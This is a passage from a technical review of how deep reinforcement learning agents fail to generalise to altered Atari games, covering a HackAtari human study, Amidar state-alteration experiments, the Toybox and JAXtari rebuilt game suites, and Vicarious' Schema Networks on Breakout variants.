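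The participants may have had another advantage. A sample page from the study names the modification, so people were apparently told what would change before they played. A player who reads that the cars have stopped has done part of the adapting before the game begins, whereas an agent cannot use such a message. Testing a group of people who received no description would show how much this matters.

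### How the variants were chosen

Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variants for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. That makes sense for testing whether people can handle changes that defeat agents, but it means the agents' average loss on these variants is not an estimate of their average loss on simplifications in general.

A rough calculation shows how much such a selection could matter. HackAtari has about six variants per game. Suppose an agent fails on any given variant with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that it fails on at least one of six is

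1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

A researcher who picked the worst variant of each game would then find a failure in about 11 of 15 games, even though the agent copes with four variants out of five. The actual selection was less extreme because it also used other criteria. But it did not use the human scores, so it lowers the agents' results without lowering the people's.

IMPALA's smaller average drop may also be partly due to how the variants were selected. Four of the six algorithms (DQN, M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN) belong to the same family, so a variant on which only that family does badly can count as one on which most agents do badly, while a variant on which only IMPALA does badly can't. However, PPO is also outside the DQN family, and it lost more than twice as much as IMPALA.

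The obvious remedy is to report results for every variant, including those that agents handle well. The same group came closer to this in 2026 with *JAXtari*, which tested PPO agents on all the modifications built into 15 rewritten games. The agents performed worse on most modifications, including simplifications, and rarely improved. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, at least for PPO. But the same people again designed the modifications and ran the test, and changes written by someone else would be more convincing.

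### Limits and replies

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues wrote that HackAtari's main limitation was that it covered only Atari games, and warned that results might not carry over to more complex settings such as 3D games. They also considered their first human study too small and were preparing another with more people and more variants.

There seems to be no published rebuttal of the 2025 study. The most relevant criticism comes from the same group's *JAXtari*, which says, "Not every modification defines a meaningful generalization test." It explains that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best way to play, which makes the comparison ambiguous. It recommends reporting simplifications separately from visual changes, changed rewards and harder variants. Kangaroo without enemies would still be hard to classify, because removing the enemies simplifies the game for a person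 but changes the reward for an agent that relies on punching monkeys for points.

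## Amidar with one line segment filled in

Amidar is a 1982 maze game in which the player colours in the line segments of a grid by walking along them. The agent earns a reward the first time it covers each segment, and the episode ends when one of five enemies touches the player. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent on this game and then started it on a board with one segment already filled in. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, although everything else was the same.

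The change fills in one of the board's 88 segments, which brings the player slightly closer to finishing the level. It leaves almost all of the reward in place, unlike removing the monkeys in Kangaroo.

### The rebuilt game and the agent

Witty and colleagues wrote a version of Amidar called Intervenidar. It closely copies the Atari game but lets the experimenter choose which segments exist, which are already filled, where the player and the enemies stand, and how the enemies move.

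By default, the enemies follow a lookup table that lists their positions at each moment, so they take the same paths in every game whatever the player does. The player also always starts in the same place. An agent could therefore do well by learning a route that avoids the enemies. In *Toybox* (2019), Tosch, Clary and colleagues later changed how the enemies move and concluded that agents had mostly memorised the enemies' paths.

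The agent was a DQN with three later improvements. One of them, double Q-learning, uses one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate how good actions are. The agent trained for about 50 million actions, by which time its reward had levelled off.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

A state is a full description of the game at one moment, including the positions of the player and enemies and the segments filled so far. Witty and colleagues divide the possible states into three sets and name a kind of generalisation for each:

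| Set | States it contains | Success there |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (S_on) | Those the trained agent meets when it plays from the normal start | Repetition |
| Off-policy (S_off) | Those another player could reach from the normal start, but this agent does not | Interpolation |
| Unreachable (S_unreachable) | Valid states that no player can reach from the normal start | Extrapolation |

An agent "meets" or "reaches" a state if its probability of encountering that state is above a small threshold α. A state is valid if the game's rules determine what happens next, so a screen of random pixels does not count as an unreachable state of Amidar.

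A simple grid illustrates the third set. Suppose a player starts partway along the left edge and must move one column right at every step, either straight or diagonally. The player can never reach the upper left corner, but if placed there, could still reach the goal. The corner is therefore a valid state that training never includes.

The definitions compare three quantities. The agent's own estimate of the reward to come from state s is v̂(s), the reward it actually goes on to collect on average is v_π(s), and the most that any player could collect is v*(s). Later rewards count for less in all three. An agent has high repetition performance if

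|v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v*(s) − v_π(s) < β, for every s in S_on

where δ and β are small tolerances. The first condition requires the agent to predict its own results accurately, and the second requires it to play almost as well as possible.

Interpolation and extrapolation impose the same two conditions on each action separately:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β, for every action a

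This must hold in every state in S_off for interpolation and in every state in S_unreachable for extrapolation. Here q̂(s, a) is the network's output, written Q(s, a) earlier.

Ordinary Atari scores test only repetition. An agent can achieve interpolation, which seems more demanding, without generalising. For example, it could store a separate value for every state in a huge table. If it explores long enough to visit every reachable state, it can fill the table with correct values and satisfy the definitions of both repetition and interpolation. It would have no value for a state missing from the table, so only the extrapolation test would show that it hasn't generalised. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Explore-Go*, that even a completely overfitted agent could handle reachable test states perfectly.

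Unreachable states are also useful in practice because an evaluator knows that the agent has never seen them. An outside evaluator often has no record of an agent's training and can't tell which other off-policy states it visited.

### Value estimate error and total accumulated reward

The definitions demand success in every state of a set, which nobody can check in a game of this size. The experiments instead take samples of states and measure two things:

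value estimate error: VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

total accumulated reward: TAR(s) = the average sum of rewards that the agent collects from s onwards

If the agent estimates a state's value at 12 and then collects 2 from there, its value estimate error is 10. A positive error means the estimate was too high.

Reward and value estimate error can each mislead when used alone. If an enemy is about to catch the player whatever the player does, every agent earns nothing, but an agent that predicts zero has judged the state correctly. An agent that stood still and correctly expected to earn nothing would have no value estimate error, even though it couldn't play.

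Because the best possible reward is unknown, Witty and colleagues also trained a from-scratch baseline agent on each kind of altered board.

### How the researchers produced the test states

They produced off-policy states in three ways, none of which requires a rebuilt game. Each time, the tested agent had to take over a game in progress, after between 100 and 900 steps:

- **Random actions:** The agent plays normally up to that point, then takes 10 or 20 random actions before it continues.
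- **Human starts:** Four people played 30 games each. The researchers drew 75 long sequences from these games and took nine states from each, or 675 in all.
- **Agent swaps:** A different trained agent plays first. The stand-ins were the standard agent and four versions with a smaller network or more random exploration.

Unreachable states require a change to the game itself. The researchers made five kinds of change, always before play began:

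- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They shifted one enemy by 1 to 20 steps along its path.
- They added one vertical line segment.
- They filled between one and four segments that were not next to each other.
- They started the player at a random free spot, at least one tile away from any enemy.

No player can produce these starting positions. For example, a player can reach another part of the board only by walking there, which takes time and colours the lines along the way.

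### Results on the altered boards

Filling segments and moving the player did the most damage. The agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering a single segment.

The agent may have gotten stuck. If it always takes the action with the highest value, and that action pushes the player against the edge of a path, the next screen looks almost the same and the network is likely to choose the same action again. A few random moves during the test would show whether the agent could keep playing once freed. If it could, the tenfold loss would come from one bad choice near the start, and the size of the drop would be a poor measure of how much the agent had failed to learn.

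The agents trained on the altered boards show that most of the changes did not make the game much harder to learn. Their rewards, as a share of the standard agent's, were:

| Change | Agent trained with the change |
|---|---|
| Added segment | 94% |
| Random player position | 90% |
| Filled segments | 77% |
| Shifted enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |

An agent trained with filled segments thus earns about 77% of the usual reward. If the default-trained agent earns a tenth of the usual reward, as in the opening example, it earns only about 13% (10/77) as much as the agent trained with filled segments. The argument is even stronger for random player positions.

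The 14% for removed enemies is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game easier and all the segments still earn rewards. The baseline for each change was a single agent, and this one may have trained badly, as some of the specialists in Timed Breakout seem to have done. The 14% therefore can't be used to measure how hard the game is with fewer enemies.

On the normal board, the agent's value estimates had small errors and were too low about as often as they were too high. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high. Rewards were lower in conditions with larger errors, which Witty and colleagues take as a sign that the agent's choice of actions depends on how accurately it estimates a state's value.

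That relationship is partly a result of how error is measured. Suppose an agent predicts a reward of 10 in every state and collects 10, 5 and 1 in three of them. Its errors are 0, 5 and 9, so they rise as the reward falls, even though its prediction never changes. The published comparison also divides each error by the reward in that condition, which turns these figures into 0, 1 and 9 and exaggerates the pattern.

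The researchers also used the activity of the network's last hidden layer to measure how far each test state was from the states seen in training. The distances were greatest for filled segments and random player positions, the two changes that hurt performance most. The network therefore represented these boards as different from familiar ones, even though a person would see nearly the same game.

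### Taking over from another player

The agent's episodes were shorter and its value estimates less accurate in the unreachable states than in the off-policy ones. This fits the idea that extrapolation is harder than interpolation, but the tests also differ in timing, since the altered boards all begin at the start of a game and the off-policy tests begin in the middle.

Agents can do just as badly from reachable states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested a much larger version of the agent swap, with 160 agents that control simulated robots. Each agent took over from another in the middle of a successful run. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time from states in their own runs and 81.6% of the time from states in other PPO agents' runs. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it took over a body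 in a different one. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time.

The robots' value estimates did partly predict failure. For agents trained with SAC, another common algorithm, the average estimate on the humanoid was 590 in states they had reached themselves. In states where they took over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 when they went on to succeed and 103 when they failed. An estimate can therefore be too high in an unfamiliar state and still be lower than usual. Lan and colleagues used this to improve training by restarting agents from their own earlier states, favouring those with low estimates. The failure rate of SAC agents taking over from one another fell from 38.0% to 5.8%.

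### Changing how the agent trains

Witty and colleagues tried three ways to make the Amidar agent less brittle. Stopping training early helped slightly, though less than it had in Freeway. Smaller networks also helped somewhat, especially when the fully connected layers had half as many units.

The most effective change was beginning every training episode with 50 random actions. This nearly doubled the agent's reward from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board, and the agent beat the standard one in every test. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the agent trained for that condition. But very low scores remained low even when doubled. On boards with filled segments, an agent that went from 10% to 20% of the usual reward would reach only about a quarter of the baseline.

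Random actions at the start can't produce a board with segments filled in advance, so it isn't obvious why they should help. Weltevrede and colleagues offer an explanation using a small cross-shaped maze with the goal in the centre. In training, each arm of the cross has its own background colour, so an agent that goes straight to the goal can choose its direction by colour alone. An agent that first wanders into the other arms sees each colour together with every direction. Colour then no longer predicts the right move, so the agent has to use its position. In their experiment, agents that explored first coped with backgrounds they had never seen, while ordinary PPO agents did not.

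Something similar may happen in Amidar. On the agent's usual route, each pattern of filled lines always appears with the same enemy positions and the same right move. Fifty random actions vary these combinations, which should make the agent depend less on any one exact screen image.

### Retraining for new enemy movement

Witty and colleagues also tested whether agents that played better on altered boards had learned more reusable visual features. They froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the later layers for 25 million steps on a game in which the enemies chose their turns based on the nearby track instead of following the lookup table.

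The agents with more exploration did not consistently do better here, despite their clear advantage on the altered boards. The researchers contrast this with image recognition, where networks that generalise well also tend to have features that transfer well.

The result is less surprising if exploration mainly improves the later layers, because the experiment retrained those layers and so may have erased the advantage. Discarding the later layers also usually hurt the DQN agents of Farebrother and colleagues.

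### Small changes and changes of rules

Witty and colleagues stress that their changes are small and not adversarial. An adversarial attack searches for the alteration that hurts a particular network most, often by adjusting pixels in ways people can't see. The researchers chose the kinds of change but selected the segment, enemy or position to alter at random. The average results therefore don't represent worst cases, although the opening example is a single illustration. The changes also affect the game itself, not just its picture.

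Some of the changes are smaller than others. Filling one segment alters little else, but moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy and makes any memorised route useless. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists moving the agent to a new position as an example of a "fat-hand" intervention, which unintentionally changes other things that matter. A drop in performance after such a change is harder to trace to one cause. It is also debatable whether these boards are a fair test, since no normal game can start from any of them.

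The evidence covers one game and one family of agents. The journal version, *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2021), describes DQNs as the focus of the analysis, so it does not support extending the result to PPO or IMPALA.

Witty and colleagues also distinguish their altered boards from changes to the transition rules, which determine how one state leads to the next. They consider such changes better described as transfer learning, so they treat the new enemy movement as a separate experiment. New rules can change the best action in every state, whereas an agent that starts in an unfamiliar state may later reach a familiar one and use what it knows.

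That reason fits the filled segment well, because once the player has coloured the lines around it, the board may look like one from training. It doesn't fit all five changes. An added segment and a missing enemy are permanent, so the agent never gets back to a board it has seen. An added segment changes the state if the board's layout counts as part of the state, and the rules if it doesn't.

By the same distinction, heavier traffic in Freeway and a motionless opponent in Pong test transfer, because both change how the game develops from one moment to the next. Starting the Space Invaders shields one pixel to the side is closer to filling in the segment in Amidar.

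## Atari games rebuilt for testing: Toybox and JAXtari

Witty and colleagues could start Amidar with a segment already filled in because they had rewritten the game. Two other projects rebuilt sets of Atari games for the same purpose. Toybox (2018) has three games, and JAXtari (2026) has 45.

### Why rebuild a game

An emulator runs a cartridge's program without showing how the program works. The original games' source code is not available, and written descriptions of their rules are scarce and sometimes wrong. For example, Tosch and colleagues noticed that the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. Anyone who wants to edit a game's memory has to find out what each byte does, and some edits have no effect, such as changing one of the two bytes for the opponent's height in Pong.

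Memory edits also can't change a game's rules. To change how the enemies move in Amidar, for example, a researcher would have to calculate each enemy's position and write it into memory after every frame.

In 2019, Tosch and colleagues wrote that none of their tests was possible in ALE. That claim was too strong, because HackAtari later removed the Space Invaders shields with a memory edit. In their first paper, from 2018, they had claimed only that such tests would take a lot of time to reverse-engineer.

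### How Toybox works

Toybox contains Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, written in Rust. Each game stores the settings that normally stay fixed during a game separately from the data that can change between frames. A researcher can pause the game at any moment, export the changeable data, edit it and resume play from the edited version.

To set up a nearly finished tunnel in Breakout, for instance, a researcher exports the game state, removes all but one brick from a column, loads the edited state and lets the agent continue playing. Each of the 2019 tests took at most 200 lines of code, not counting the code to load the agent.

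The copies are also faster than the originals. On a laptop, Toybox ran Breakout at 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE. Through the standard interface that agents use, Toybox ran at 7,200 and ALE at 3,400, so Toybox was about twice as fast in practice.

### Comparing the copies with the originals

Tosch and colleagues asked Atari enthusiasts for comments on the copies, but they relied mainly on the scores of trained agents, because different things can confuse people and networks. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms (PPO, A2C and ACKTR) for 50 million steps. Each agent played 30 games. If a copy is faithful, the scores should be similar to those in ALE, and the agents should rank in roughly the same order.

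They judged the scores and rankings similar enough, except in Space Invaders. Toybox has only the first level of that game, while agents in ALE can go on to later ones, so the scores are not comparable.

Similar scores are only modest evidence that a copy is faithful to the original, because two versions of a game can be equally hard to learn and still differ in details that disrupt a trained network. Running ALE-trained agents on the copies without further training would be a stricter test. One known difference is that the console draws only some of the moving objects in each frame, so an enemy can be missing from a screen of the original Amidar but present in the copy. According to the Toybox project page, both versions have idiosyncrasies, but the copies capture the core gameplay.

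The agents in the first Toybox tests had also trained in Toybox and had never played the original, so these differences can't explain their failures. The differences can only limit how far the results apply to agents trained in ALE.

### Launching the ball at 72 angles

A Breakout agent may have learned to hit the ball wherever it goes, or it may have learned only the few paths that the ball takes after a normal launch. To find out which, Tosch and colleagues tested two PPO agents in 2018. One averaged 407 of a possible 864 points in the normal game after 10 million training steps, and the other averaged 777 after 50 million.

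The researchers varied the launch angle in steps of 5 degrees, which gives 72 angles. Each agent had 30 tries per angle, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play. A ball launched horizontally bounces between the side walls forever, so no player could score from it. At all the other angles, the agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once.

A test that requires only one success in 30 tries is easy to pass. An agent that clears the wall on only one try in five will succeed at least once in 30 tries more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.8³⁰). The average scores were much lower than the best ones and varied widely. Even so, an agent that had only memorised the normal launch should have lost the ball immediately at most of these angles, so the test is good evidence against pure memorisation.

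The unfamiliar angle probably doesn't last long, because the ball's direction after a hit depends on where it meets the paddle. The agent can play normally after one unusual catch. Near-vertical launches were harder for the agent with more training. It sometimes kept the paddle under the middle of the board and repeatedly hit the ball straight up without making progress.

### A nearly finished tunnel

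Breakout agents are well known for digging tunnels through the wall of bricks. Once they have cleared a column, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce above the wall, destroying many bricks quickly. The developers of DQN suggested in 2015 that their agent had learned to do this as a strategy. Greydanus and colleagues later described an agent that enters and leaves a "tunneling mode", in a passage that Atrey and colleagues quote.

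Tosch and colleagues tested this claim with the same two PPO agents. For each brick, they removed the others in its column and counted the steps each agent took to hit it. The highest bricks are hard for any player to reach through such a narrow gap, so slow times there would not mean much. But an agent that looks for unfinished tunnels should hit the remaining brick about as quickly on the left side of the board as on the right.

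The agents showed no such symmetry. The agent with more training was very quick in one central column, slower in the column next to it and in parts of the upper left, and about equally slow everywhere else. The agent with less training preferred the right side. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Both agents kept sending the ball to their usual places, regardless of which tunnel was nearly complete.

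An agent that keeps hitting the same column will eventually dig a tunnel there and benefit from it, even if it has no concept of a tunnel. In ordinary play, this habit looks the same as a strategy of tunneling. The test distinguishes the two, and its result suggests that the agent was following a habit.

Poor aim might also explain part of the failure. In another test, the researchers left just one brick on the board. The agents again hit some bricks much faster than others, in no obvious pattern, although the agent with more training hit many more of them quickly. An agent that can't reliably hit a lone brick can't finish a chosen tunnel either, even if it assigns a high value to doing so. The network's estimated value for a board with an open tunnel might help to show whether an agent aims poorly or doesn't value the tunnel.

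The researchers rejected the tunnelling claim for their own agents, but the 2015 suggestion was about DQN. Beylier and colleagues later found that DQN agents attend to the bricks much more than PPO agents do, so the result may not apply to DQN.

### Amidar enemies that follow new rules

The claim in Amidar is that a successful agent has learned to avoid enemies. But it could also have memorised their fixed routes. Tosch and colleagues therefore ran trained agents against enemies with four movement rules:

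- **Lookup table:** The enemies take the same routes as in training.
- **Amidar movement:** An enemy keeps going up or down until it reaches the top or bottom of the board and then reverses. It does the same between the left and right edges.
- **Random:** The enemy picks a random direction at every junction.
- **Pursuit:** The enemy wanders at random until it has the player in its line of sight, then chases.

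The agent could score early in the game under every rule, because the enemies start far from the player. The researchers then placed the enemies close to the player at the start, so that the agent would have to avoid them.

The agent did surprisingly well in this harder version, but the researchers noticed that it used up its jumps at the beginning. Jumping lets the player get past an enemy. When they disabled jumps, the agent died quickly under every rule except the lookup table. They took such results as evidence that agents had mostly memorised the enemies' paths.

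The exception is less informative than it looks because moving an enemy has no lasting effect under the lookup table. The enemy returns to its listed position at the next step, so the agent survived only in the condition where the enemies did not stay close. Under the other rules, it may have died because the enemies moved in unfamiliar ways or because it was surrounded, which might defeat a good player too. Training an agent from scratch against random or pursuing enemies would show how much of the danger was avoidable.

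It is also unclear whether the agent jumps by routine or has learned something about enemies. Comparing the timing of its jumps in the two versions would help to decide, because an agent following a routine would jump at the same moments even with no enemy near, while one that had learned about enemies would jump mainly when they were close.

### One shield in Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from bombs under three shields. Greydanus and colleagues observed that their agent paid attention to the area above its cannon, and suggested that this might help it tell whether it was protected. If an agent uses shields for cover, it should spend more time under the remaining shield when the other two are gone.

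Tosch and colleagues tried this with each shield, and also ran games with all three shields and with none. They recorded the cannon's horizontal position as well as the score, because an agent can change how it plays without scoring differently. The agent stayed in its preferred positions in every condition.

This is evidence that the agent doesn't seek cover, but it may have learned that cover isn't worth much. Tosch and colleagues found that even random actions did fairly well in their version of the game, and called it "fairly uninteresting" for such tests. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained without shields outscored those trained with them, perhaps because shields also block the player's own shots.

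### Using Toybox to check attention maps

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to examine how researchers interpret attention maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on these maps, and 40 of those claims offered an explanation for what the agent was doing. They then tested three hypotheses of their own with A2C agents.

The researchers made three kinds of saliency map. One measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, another blurs small patches of the screen, and the third covers up whole objects. All three methods alter only the picture. Toybox can alter the game itself and then draw the result correctly, so the network doesn't have to process a screen the game could never produce.

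The first hypothesis was that the agent in Breakout was aiming for the gap in the bricks, because a map highlighted it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. The highlighting weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original highlighting. The map therefore depended on where the gap was, not just on whether there was one. This agrees with the behaviour of the PPO agents, which favoured certain columns.

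The second hypothesis concerned the score display in Amidar, which the maps often marked as strongly as the player. An agent that always takes the same route could use the score to tell how far along it is. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, while the rewards stayed as they were:

| Displayed score | What the agent saw |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
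| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | One number for the whole game |
| Decreasing | A score that started at 3,000 and fell at every step |

All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early. The score display has no effect on the enemies or the board, so the agent must have been using it in some way, much as agents in Pong use the opponent's paddle. It is less clear that the agent used the score to track its progress through the game. If it did, a fixed number should do at least as much harm as an erratic one, but Atrey and colleagues single out the erratic displays as degrading performance.

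The maps barely changed, even when the agent played much worse. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward never exceeded 0.29, so one accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in the other. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they did not indicate how much a particular change would harm the agent's play.

The third hypothesis was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. In the maps that cover up objects, distance and attention were almost unrelated. In the maps that blur patches, all five enemies received somewhat more attention when they were near during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and attention of −0.19 to −0.32. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Enemies in Amidar follow fixed routes, so they come close at particular moments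 and places. The agent's attention may depend on those moments instead of on the distance.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses rather than confirm them. Their results support that advice but come from one algorithm and two games.

### JAXtari and its two kinds of modification

Toybox showed that editable games can be useful, but its three games are too few for a broad survey. *JAXtari*, released in October 2026, covers 45. Its developers wrote the games in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a program at once on a graphics processor. PPO agents that learn from pixels took an average of 32 minutes to complete 100 million steps (400 million frames) on a single processor.

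A researcher can change a game in two ways:

- **An internal modification** replaces part of the game's code before the program is compiled. It can change rules, speeds, collisions or images.
- **A post-step modification** lets the normal rules run and then edits the resulting state, for example by moving an object or changing the reward.

The developers demonstrate both by removing the monkeys from Kangaroo. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step version switches the monkeys off again after every step. This resembles a memory edit and has a similar weakness, because anything a monkey did during the step may already have affected the rest of the game.

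Internal modifications can also separate an object's appearance from its effects. For example, one modification replaces the coconuts in Kangaroo with fireballs and has separate settings for the image and the object's size. The same method could show why agents fail with the wide cannon in Space Invaders.

### Checking 45 games

The developers checked their games in four stages:

1. A language model reads the manuals and online documentation and writes a list of the game's rules.
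2. A second language model looks for each rule in the new code. It also flags any code that doesn't correspond to a listed rule.
3. Human experts review both results. For flagged code, they play the original next to the copy.
4. PPO agents train on both versions with the same settings, and the developers compare their learning curves.

In Frostbite, the player can reverse the drifting ice, but doing so removes one block from the igloo. The second model detected that the copy removed no block once the igloo was complete, a rule missing from the list. The experts then confirmed that the original game does the same.

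The first three stages can catch a documented rule that the code lacks, or code that has no documented rule behind it, but not a quirk of the original game that is missing from both the manual and the copy. Someone might notice such a quirk while playing, or it might affect the learning curves, but if it hardly changes the score, it could go undetected.

The developers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the copies match the original games exactly. Timing, collisions and rare events may differ slightly, and the copies generate random numbers differently. As with Toybox, this matters less when training and testing both use the copy.

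### PPO on 15 games

For the zero-shot tests, the developers trained PPO agents on the normal versions of 15 games for 10 million steps, with three random seeds per game. They then ran each agent ten times on every available modification and calculated

performance change = ((S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)) / |S_org − R_org|

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels refer to the modified and original games.

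Random play is scored separately on each version, which matters when a change makes the game easier. Suppose an agent scores 110 on the original, where random play scores 10, and 60 on an easier variant, where random play scores 50. If 10 is subtracted from both of the agent's scores, its margin over random play falls from 100 to 50, a 50% drop. If each version's own random score is subtracted, the margin falls from 100 to 10, a 90% drop, because this excludes the 40 extra points that even random play earns on the variant.

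Most modifications reduced the agents' performance, and in several games the agents failed when only the images changed. A person might need a moment to recognise the new objects but could then play as before.

The developers also cite the average absolute change, which stayed well above zero, as a sign that scores collapsed consistently. This adds little, because an absolute change is positive whether a score rises or falls. If one score rises by 10% and another falls by 10%, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 10%. The evidence for a general decline comes from the signed changes.

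Each game began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, but sticky actions were off during training. The agents therefore had less need to learn to handle small disturbances than they would under the recommended ALE settings. Repeating the test with sticky actions would show whether leaving them off made the agents more brittle.

### What JAXtari leaves out

JAXtari doesn't include the console's mode and difficulty switches, so it can't directly repeat the experiments on the 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. For example, none of its six built-in Space Invaders modifications hides the invaders, so researchers would have to write that change themselves.

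Kangaroo has 25 modifications and Skiing has 18, while 22 of the 45 games, including Amidar, have none yet. Two of Alien's modifications resemble the filled segment in Amidar, because the player starts with most of the eggs, or all but one, already gone.

Some modifications change the goal or the best way to play. One version of Seaquest penalises shooting. In a version of Space Invaders without dangerous bombs, the goal is the same but dodging now wastes time. An agent that still dodges would score less than it could, even though it sees the game correctly.

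JAXtari is fast enough to make it practical to train baseline agents from scratch on each of its roughly 250 modifications. Training three agents per modification for 100 million steps each, at 32 minutes per agent, would take about 400 hours on one graphics processor. The developers estimate that they used roughly 500 hours for the whole project.

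## Schema Networks and the altered Breakout games

One of the best-known examples of an agent failing on an altered Atari game comes from *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company Vicarious. A Breakout agent played badly after the researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. They had written their own version of Breakout so that they could change its layout. They mainly wanted to promote their own agent, which learns a game's rules and plans with them, and they used the failing agent as the comparison.

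### What a schema is

A Schema Network receives a list of entities instead of a picture. In the Breakout experiments, every pixel of every object is an entity with a position and one of 53 labels. There are 21 labels for parts of a brick, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball.

A schema is a learned rule that predicts an attribute of an entity, or a reward, one step ahead. It lists conditions that must all hold now. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) describes one such rule for the paddle. Written out for the pixel at the paddle's left end, it is:

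*If* the left end of the paddle is at column x, *and* the space at column x − 1 is empty, *and* the player presses "left", *then* the left end of the paddle will be at column x − 1 at the next step.

The rule is a template that applies wherever its conditions hold. It doesn't specify a column or height, so a rule learned with the paddle in its usual place works just as well when the paddle is a few pixels higher.

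The network combines the conditions within a rule with AND, and different rules that predict the same thing with OR:

AND(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ = 1) × … × P(vₙ = 1)

OR(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − P(v₁ = 1)) × … × (1 − P(vₙ = 1))

If one rule predicts a reward for hitting a red brick and another for hitting a blue one, the network predicts a reward when either rule applies. The rules in these experiments are certain, so every probability is 0 or 1 and the formulas reduce to ordinary logic. When no rule predicts that an object will move, the network predicts that it will stay where it is.

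### How the network learns its rules

The agent gathers data by playing with the rules it has so far, plus an occasional random action. Each record describes one entity, its neighbours within a fixed distance and the action taken, together with what happened next. Here are four invented records for the paddle rule:

| Record | "Left" pressed | Space to the left empty | Ball nearby | Paddle moved left |
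|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | no |

The algorithm picks a record of a move that no existing rule predicts, such as A. It then looks for a rule that covers A and as many other moves as possible without predicting a move that didn't happen. To compare candidate rules, it counts how many of a rule's conditions each record fails to meet. A rule that requires all three conditions has a count of 0 for A and 1 for each of the others, so it gives no false alarms but misses B. Without the condition about the ball, the count is 0 for A and B and still 1 for C and D, so the rule covers both moves and gives no false alarms.

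The algorithm then drops any condition the rule doesn't need, adds the rule to the network, and starts again with the moves that remain unexplained. Checking every possible set of rules would take far too long, so the researchers use linear programming, a fast optimisation method that lets a condition be partly included during the search. They then round any partly included condition to either included or excluded.

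This method needs a game without randomness. If the same situation sometimes leads to a move and sometimes doesn't, any rule that predicts the move will sometimes predict it when it doesn't happen. Sticky actions would cause this problem, but the Vicarious games did not use them. Vicarious argued that its generalisation tests already ruled out memorisation, but acknowledged that games without randomness are easier for the algorithm to learn.

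### Planning backwards from a reward

Once it has rules, the agent chooses its actions in four steps:

1. It applies the rules forwards over a fixed number of time steps to find rewards that might be within reach.
2. It takes the earliest positive reward and works backwards through the rules. A brick breaks if the ball reaches it, the ball reaches it after bouncing off the paddle at a certain spot, and the paddle gets to that spot if the agent presses "left" three times.
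3. It adjusts the plan to avoid as many negative rewards as it can.
4. It carries out the plan and then plans again.

The forward step can make an impossible reward look reachable, because if an object could move to either of two places, the calculation may treat it as being in both. The backward search detects this error, and the agent tries the next reward.

A3C, the comparison agent, learns which action to take for each screen and does not separately predict where the ball will go. When the layout changes, a Schema Network can use its old rules to make a new plan, whereas A3C has only the responses it learned on the old layout.

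### The variants and the scores

Kansky and colleagues tested both agents on five variants:

- **Offset paddle:** The paddle is a few pixels higher than usual.
- **Middle wall:** A wall in the middle of the screen blocks many shots, so the agent has to aim around it.
- **Random target:** A group of bricks disappears when the ball hits it and reappears somewhere else.
- **Juggling:** There are three balls and no bricks. The agent loses points when a ball gets past the paddle.
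- **Half negative bricks:** Bricks of six colours earn a point and bricks of two colours cost one. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test the good bricks fill one half of the wall and the bad ones the other.

For the first four variants, A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game. The Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version called Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to them. For the negative bricks, both trained for 200,000 frames on the mixed colours. These are the average scores per game, with standard deviations:

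| Game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 ± 6.2 |
| Offset paddle | 0.6 ± 20.1 | 11.1 ± 17.4 | 41.4 ± 6.3 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 ± 17.4 | 8.0 ± 14.6 | 35.2 ± 12.2 |
| Random target | 6.8 ± 5.0 | 6.9 ± 6.2 | 21.4 ± 5.0 |
| Juggling | −39.4 ± 14.6 | −17.5 ± 17.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Half negative bricks | −3.8 ± 7.6 | 1.6 ± 6.4 | 5.8 ± 4.3 |

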